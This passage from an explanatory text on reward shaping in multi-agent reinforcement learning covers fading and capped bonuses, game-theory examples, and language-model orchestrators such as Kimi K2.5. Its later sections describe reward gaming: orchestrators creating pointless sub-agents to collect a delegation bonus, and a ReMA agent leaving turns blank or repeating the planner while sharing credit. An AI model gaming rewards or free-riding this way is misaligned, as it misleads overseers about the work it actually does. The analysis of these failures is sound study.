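| A separate policy for each reward | Won close to 100% |

The damage bonus's poor performance is a little surprising, because a team wins by killing every enemy and therefore does all the damage possible. If late damage counted as much as early damage, no defeat could earn a higher bonus than a win.

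Discounting may explain it. Suppose the enemies have 100 points of health in total. A team that charges straight in wins half its battles and does 60 points of damage in the others, for an average of 80. A careful team always wins but does its damage 25 steps later, which with γ = 0.99 is worth 77.8. Adding the win reward of 1 raises the totals to about 80.5 and 78.6, so charging still has the higher return. The win reward would have to be about 8 to reverse this. The agents may also have settled on charging because it was the first behavior that earned them reward.

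### A policy for each reward

Yang and colleagues' method, MATE (Multi-agent Task Ensemble), is unrelated to the token-exchange method of the same name. Each agent has a separate policy for each bonus, another for the original reward, and a controller that picks which policy chooses the action at each step. The controller learns only from the original reward, so if following the policy for the damage bonus loses battles, it learns to pick that policy less often.

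The program records each step with both its damage bonus and its win reward, and every policy trains on every step, no matter which policy chose the action. This avoids the sparse-reward problem because a damage policy that wins half its battles gives the win policy plenty of wins to learn from, which the win policy could hardly have produced by itself.

Q-learning can use this shared experience directly, because its update uses the value of the best next action, not the one the agent took. Policy-gradient methods assume that the policy being updated also chose the actions, so Yang and colleagues added a correction, MA-Trace, to the policy-gradient version. Corrections of this kind give a step less weight if the policy being updated would rarely have taken that action.

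The drawback is that each agent needs m + 2 policies for m bonuses, so five bonuses require seven policies per agent. The designer also can't simply discard the bonus policies after training, since the controller may still be using them.

Yang and colleagues state that MATE converges to the optimal joint policy with tabular Q-learning. This holds if one learner controls all the agents' actions, because the team then faces an ordinary Markov decision process. The usual proof doesn't cover independent learners, which could still end up idle in the box game. The results also come from a single small map, so they are weak evidence for the claim that MATE works with any bonus.

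The other method that won nearly every battle, IRAT, comes from an older paper, *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). IRAT gives each agent just two policies. The individual policy learns from the bonus and chooses every action during training. The team policy learns from the original reward, using the individual policy's experience. Early on, a penalty for differing from the individual policy helps the team policy learn basic skills. Later, this penalty fades and a second penalty grows, pulling the individual policy towards the team policy so that it explores where the team reward is. After training, the agents use only the team policy.

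Wang and colleagues designed two tasks to show how a sensible-looking bonus can go wrong:

- In Spread, four agents look for two landmarks, and at least two agents must be at a landmark together to discover it. Each agent pays a penalty equal to its distance from the nearest undiscovered landmark. If two agents hover 0.1 away from one landmark and the other is 2 away, discovering the near one makes their penalty 20 times larger.
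- In Attack, three agents must reach a landmark at the same moment. A bonus rewards them for avoiding collisions, but the landmark is smaller than the agents, so they can't all reach it without colliding.

In Spread, agents that learned only from the team reward found nothing useful, and most methods that used the bonus found one landmark per episode. IRAT found more than one and earned more team reward. In Attack, IRAT earned far more team reward than the other methods. It earned less of the individual bonus than agents trained on that bonus alone, because its successful attacks caused collisions. Without the later pull on the individual policies, they drifted back to collecting the bonus, and the team policies had less useful experience to learn from.

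IRAT's advantage was smaller in a five-against-five football task with bonuses for positioning, shooting, passing and keeping the ball. IRAT averaged six goals per 3,000-step game within 5 million training steps, while the other methods needed at least 20 million. But agents rewarded only for goals eventually scored just as many.

### When a bonus can be withdrawn

Fading out the bonus is simpler, since each agent needs only one policy. In training episode k, the agents learn from

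r′ = r + wₖF,

where the weight wₖ falls to zero. After that, they are playing the original game again, but they start from the behaviour the bonus taught them. If this behaviour is not an equilibrium of the original game, continued learning will tend to undo it.

Take the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, and add a bonus b for hunting. Against a partner that hunts with probability p, hunting is the better choice when 4p + b > 3, or

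p > (3 − b)/4.

A bonus above 3 for hunting makes it the best choice whatever the partner does, so both agents learn to hunt. When the bonus ends, neither gains by going back to the safe option, because hunting together gives each agent a reward of 4 and the safe option gives 3.

The designer still has to wait long enough before removing the bonus. Without it, hunting is the better choice only if the partner hunts more than 75% of the time. If the bonus stops when both agents hunt 60% of the time, hunting earns an average of 2.4, less than playing safe does, so the agents stop hunting. The designer can instead reduce the bonus gradually as the agents hunt more often. It has to stay above 0.6 when they hunt 60% of the time, and it can be removed once they hunt more than 75% of the time. The bonus may not need to start at 3. A partner that picks at random hunts half the time, so a bonus slightly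 above 1 is enough to make hunting the better choice at first.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, by contrast, a bonus above 2 for cooperating makes cooperation the best choice whatever the other agent does. Once the bonus falls below 2, an agent does better by defecting against a cooperator. While it is between 1 and 2, the only pure equilibria have one agent defecting and the other cooperating, as under partial reward sharing. Below 1, both defect. Fading the bonus slowly can therefore lead the agents through a period in which one exploits the other before both return to defecting.

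This assumes that agents can't respond to what happened in earlier rounds. If they can, each might cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever. An agent that defects first would then get 5 once and 1 in every later round. This makes cooperation an equilibrium for any γ above one half, so agents that learn to cooperate through a temporary bonus might continue after it is withdrawn.

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, ran nearly this experiment. An outside planner rewarded or fined two learners, choosing the amounts by anticipating their next updates, much as LOLA does. After 4,000 episodes the researchers switched the planner off and let the agents play another 4,000. Mutual cooperation always paid 3 each and mutual defection 1 each. The table shows how likely both agents were to cooperate, averaged over ten runs:

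| Game | Lone defector gets | Lone cooperator gets | Never a planner | Planner active | After switching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 2 | 0 | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Chicken | 3.5 | 2 | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 0 | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |

In this stag hunt, cooperating earns more reward than defecting if the partner cooperates more than half the time. The agents began by cooperating 25% of the time, and the planner raised this well above 50%, so they no longer needed the planner. In Chicken, an agent can gain 0.5 by defecting against a cooperator, but the other agent then does better to keep cooperating. The 53.8% figure has a standard deviation of 29 points. Because agents gain so little from defecting, some pairs may still have been changing when the test ended, and a longer test would probably have given a lower figure.

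In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner's payments shrank towards zero while the planner was still active. It had learned to fine defection instead of rewarding cooperation, so no fines were due when nobody defected. The agents' behaviour after the planner was removed showed that they still needed the threat of a fine. A bonus or fine that has shrunk to almost nothing may therefore still be unsafe to remove.

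### What happens during the change

Changing the reward during training makes learning harder, even when the final behaviour is an equilibrium. An agent's expected reward shifts both because its partners are learning and because the designer is changing wₖ.

Yang and colleagues found that switching abruptly from the damage bonus to the win reward could destabilise learning, especially in methods that choose actions by their learned values. They don't explain why, but the size of the values may contribute. Suppose that, just before a battle ends, an agent values two actions at 80 and 78 under the damage bonus. Under the win reward, neither is worth more than 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first update lowers the preferred action's value from 80 to about 72, so the agent switches to the other action without any evidence that it is better. Until all the values have come down, the agent's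 choices depend largely on which ones it has already corrected, and its partners have to adapt to these shifting choices. Fading out the bonus gradually makes each correction smaller, but the reward keeps changing for longer.

Agents can also forget what they learned from the bonus once it is withdrawn. Wang and colleagues withdrew it halfway through training in a game where five predators chase two faster prey. The bonus rewards each predator for getting close to prey and hitting it, while the team reward requires at least two predators to hit the same prey. Without the bonus, the predators gradually lost their skill and ended up little better than agents that had never had it. In football, however, the bonus ended after 20 million of 50 million steps, and the agents scored more goals afterwards.

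The results probably differ because the original reward was enough to learn from in one case but not in the other. Agents trained on goals alone learned to play football well, though slowly, whereas predators trained on the team reward alone learned almost nothing. A bonus therefore has to get agents earning the original reward regularly before it is removed. Otherwise, removing it leaves them with a reward they earn too rarely to learn from.

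An early success with fading came from competitive games. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" to wrestle, race past each other and take penalty kicks. Winning brought 1,000 and losing −1,000. Agents that can't stand up hardly ever win, so the researchers added an exploration reward for basic skills such as staying upright and moving forward. At each step, the agents learned from

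rₜ = αₜsₜ + (1 − αₜ)R,

where sₜ is the exploration reward and R, the reward for the result, is zero until the final step. The weight αₜ fell steadily from 1 to 0, usually over the first 10–15% of training.

Bansal and colleagues then had these agents play against others that had kept the full exploration reward. The agents with the faded reward won clearly more often in wrestling and penalty kicks, and learned from less experience. The wrestlers that kept the full reward had learned to stand and move to the centre of the ring. The goalkeepers that kept it had learned to stay upright but not to defend, and the kickers carried the ball towards the goal instead of shooting, so a goalkeeper trained with the faded reward could easily stop them.

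The size of the bonus helps explain the wrestlers' behaviour. A humanoid got 5 per step for being upright, minus small penalties for effort and for distance from the centre. With a discount factor of γ = 0.995, standing for n steps earns a discounted total of 1,000 × (1 − 0.995ⁿ), and winning at that point adds 1,000 × 0.995ⁿ. Ignoring the small penalties, the sum is 1,000 for every n, so a wrestler gains nothing by winning sooner. A draw gave both wrestlers −1,000, but discounting makes that penalty small at the start of a long bout.

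These results show that the agents needed the bonus early and did better without it later. They don't show how fast to fade it, since Bansal and colleagues compared fading only with not fading. The researchers also never faded two other bonuses. A goalkeeper that made a successful save got an extra 500 for touching the ball and another 500 for still standing at the end.

### Teaching a language model to delegate

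*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes how Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used temporary bonuses to train a model to orchestrate a team of language models. The orchestrator splits a task into parts, creates sub-agents to work on them at the same time, and combines the results. For a wide web search, for instance, it might create dozens of sub-agents that each look up a few items.

Only the orchestrator learns. The sub-agents are fixed earlier versions of the model, and the training treats their answers as observations from the environment. The team froze the sub-agents because training everything together is unstable, and because the final result is a poor guide to each sub-agent's work, since a sub-agent can make a mistake when the final answer is correct or do good work when it is wrong. Freezing the sub-agents also removes the non-stationarity that their learning would cause, so the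 orchestrator has an ordinary single-agent problem, except at the point in training where the team replaced small sub-agents with larger ones.

The orchestrator learned from

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf,

where r_perf measures how well it solved the task. The bonus r_parallel rewards it for creating sub-agents. Without this bonus, an orchestrator tends to do everything itself, which the Kimi Team calls serial collapse. Suppose it solves 50% of tasks alone but only 30% when it delegates, because it delegates badly at first. Training on results alone then teaches it to stop delegating, even if practice would have raised that figure to 70%. A bonus of 0.3 makes delegating worth 0.6, and the developers can remove it once delegation succeeds more than half the time. This has the same structure as the stag hunt, except that the orchestrator has to wait for its own skill to improve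 instead of its partner's behaviour.

A bonus for creating sub-agents can lead the orchestrator to create them for no purpose. The second bonus, r_finish, is meant to prevent this by rewarding the share of subtasks that the sub-agents complete. It rules out impossible subtasks but not pointless ones, which are easy to complete. Reducing both λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training is the stronger safeguard. In its announcement of the model, Kimi describes this as staged reward shaping, which encourages parallel work first and success at the task later.

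Good delegation must still be worthwhile after the bonuses are gone, so the developers limited the number of critical steps in an episode and chose training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within that limit. The critical steps at each stage are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of its slowest sub-agent. If three sub-agents take 10, 12 and 30 steps and the orchestrator takes one, the stage uses 31 critical steps. Dividing the same work into 18, 17 and 17 steps reduces the total to 19. Adding ten more sub-agents with nothing useful to do leaves it at 19.

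Training accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together. On wide searches, the swarm scored 79.0% on a measure of correct and complete results, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times faster. The trained swarm works, but measuring how much the temporary bonuses contributed would require a comparison with a swarm trained without them. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found no other industrial system whose developers openly say they trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning, and notes that the published details are not enough to reproduce the training.

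*SwarmBench* (2026), an outside test, measured how many sub-agents each model kept running at once and how much time this saved. Kimi K2.5 ran the most, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran slightly fewer and saved at least as much time. Kimi K2.5 may have kept its habit of creating sub-agents after the bonus for doing so was withdrawn, but the benchmark compares finished models and can't trace the difference to their training.

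### Limiting a bonus instead of fading it

A frozen sub-agent can't learn to be a better helper. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, train every copy of the model together, including the copies that other copies create. Each copy learns from

R = (success at its own task) + λ × (share of its sub-agents that succeed).

With a bonus weight of λ = 0.4, an agent that solves its task while two of its four sub-agents succeed gets 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2. The bonus uses the share of sub-agents that succeed rather than their number, to avoid rewarding agents for creating more sub-agents. If each successful sub-agent added 0.4, ten trivial subtasks would add 4, compared with 1 for solving the task. Using the share caps the bonus at 0.4. An agent can still get the full bonus by delegating a single easy subtask, so the rule limits pointless delegation but doesn't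 remove the incentive for it.

Gandhi and colleagues used the bonus only where the model needed it. In a crafting game, they set its weight, λ, to zero because the untrained model already delegated some of the time. They set λ to 0.4 for questions about transcripts of at least 55,000 tokens, because the model could take in only 32,000 at once during training. A single agent could not read the whole transcript, so delegation had a clear benefit apart from the bonus. Another language model judged whether each sub-agent had succeeded, so the judge's mistakes could also affect what the agents learned.

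*Uno-Orchestra* (2026) limits its bonus in another way. Its orchestrator gets a reward of up to 1 for a correct answer, depending on cost. A wrong answer earns at most 0.10, for a plan in the proper format. Leaving cost aside, suppose a well-formatted approach succeeds with probability p. It is worth

p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.9p.

Because well-formatted failures earn a bonus, a badly formatted approach is worth choosing only if it succeeds sufficiently more often than a well-formatted one. If the well-formatted approach never succeeds, the orchestrator could still choose it over a badly formatted one that works 9% of the time. If the well-formatted approach succeeds 90% of the time, choosing it would give up at most one percentage point of success. Only failures earn the bonus, so its influence shrinks as the orchestrator improves, without a schedule. The small cap on the bonus limits the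 damage early in training but doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

### Agents that stop contributing

When language models learn together, one can also end up doing nearly all the work. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found this in ReMA, where one agent plans how to solve a maths problem and another carries out the steps. Both receive credit for the final answer. During training, the second agent increasingly left its turns blank or repeated what the planner had written.

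To measure this, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model from seeing one agent's turn and checked how much its predictions for the next turn changed. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. After training, the second agent had much less, and the pair's score on a set of 500 maths problems fell from 75.0 to 74.4. Telling the agents not to give trivial replies raised the score to 75.6. The 0.6-point drop is only three problems, so the change in influence is better evidence of laziness than the change in score.

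Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the learning rule, which divides each conversation's update by its number of turns. Suppose two conversations reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in six. Each turn of the short one gets a weight of 1/2, three times the 1/6 given to each turn of the long one. Blank replies and summaries tend to shorten conversations, so the rule favours them.

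They add that the rule also favours short conversations after a wrong answer, but the same arithmetic gives the opposite result, because each turn of a short failure receives three times the penalty of a turn in a long one. The rule therefore favours short conversations when the agents succeed and long ones when they fail, and the overall effect depends on the balance between the two. This may be one reason why removing the division reduced the laziness but did not end it.

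Their remedy also gives each turn credit for its influence on the next one, averaged over similar turns in other conversations to reduce noise. Another reward trains the second agent to discard its earlier work and start again when that helps. With the full method, the score rose to 78.4. However, a confident mistake can influence the next turn as much as a good idea does, and only the reward for the final answer distinguishes between them.
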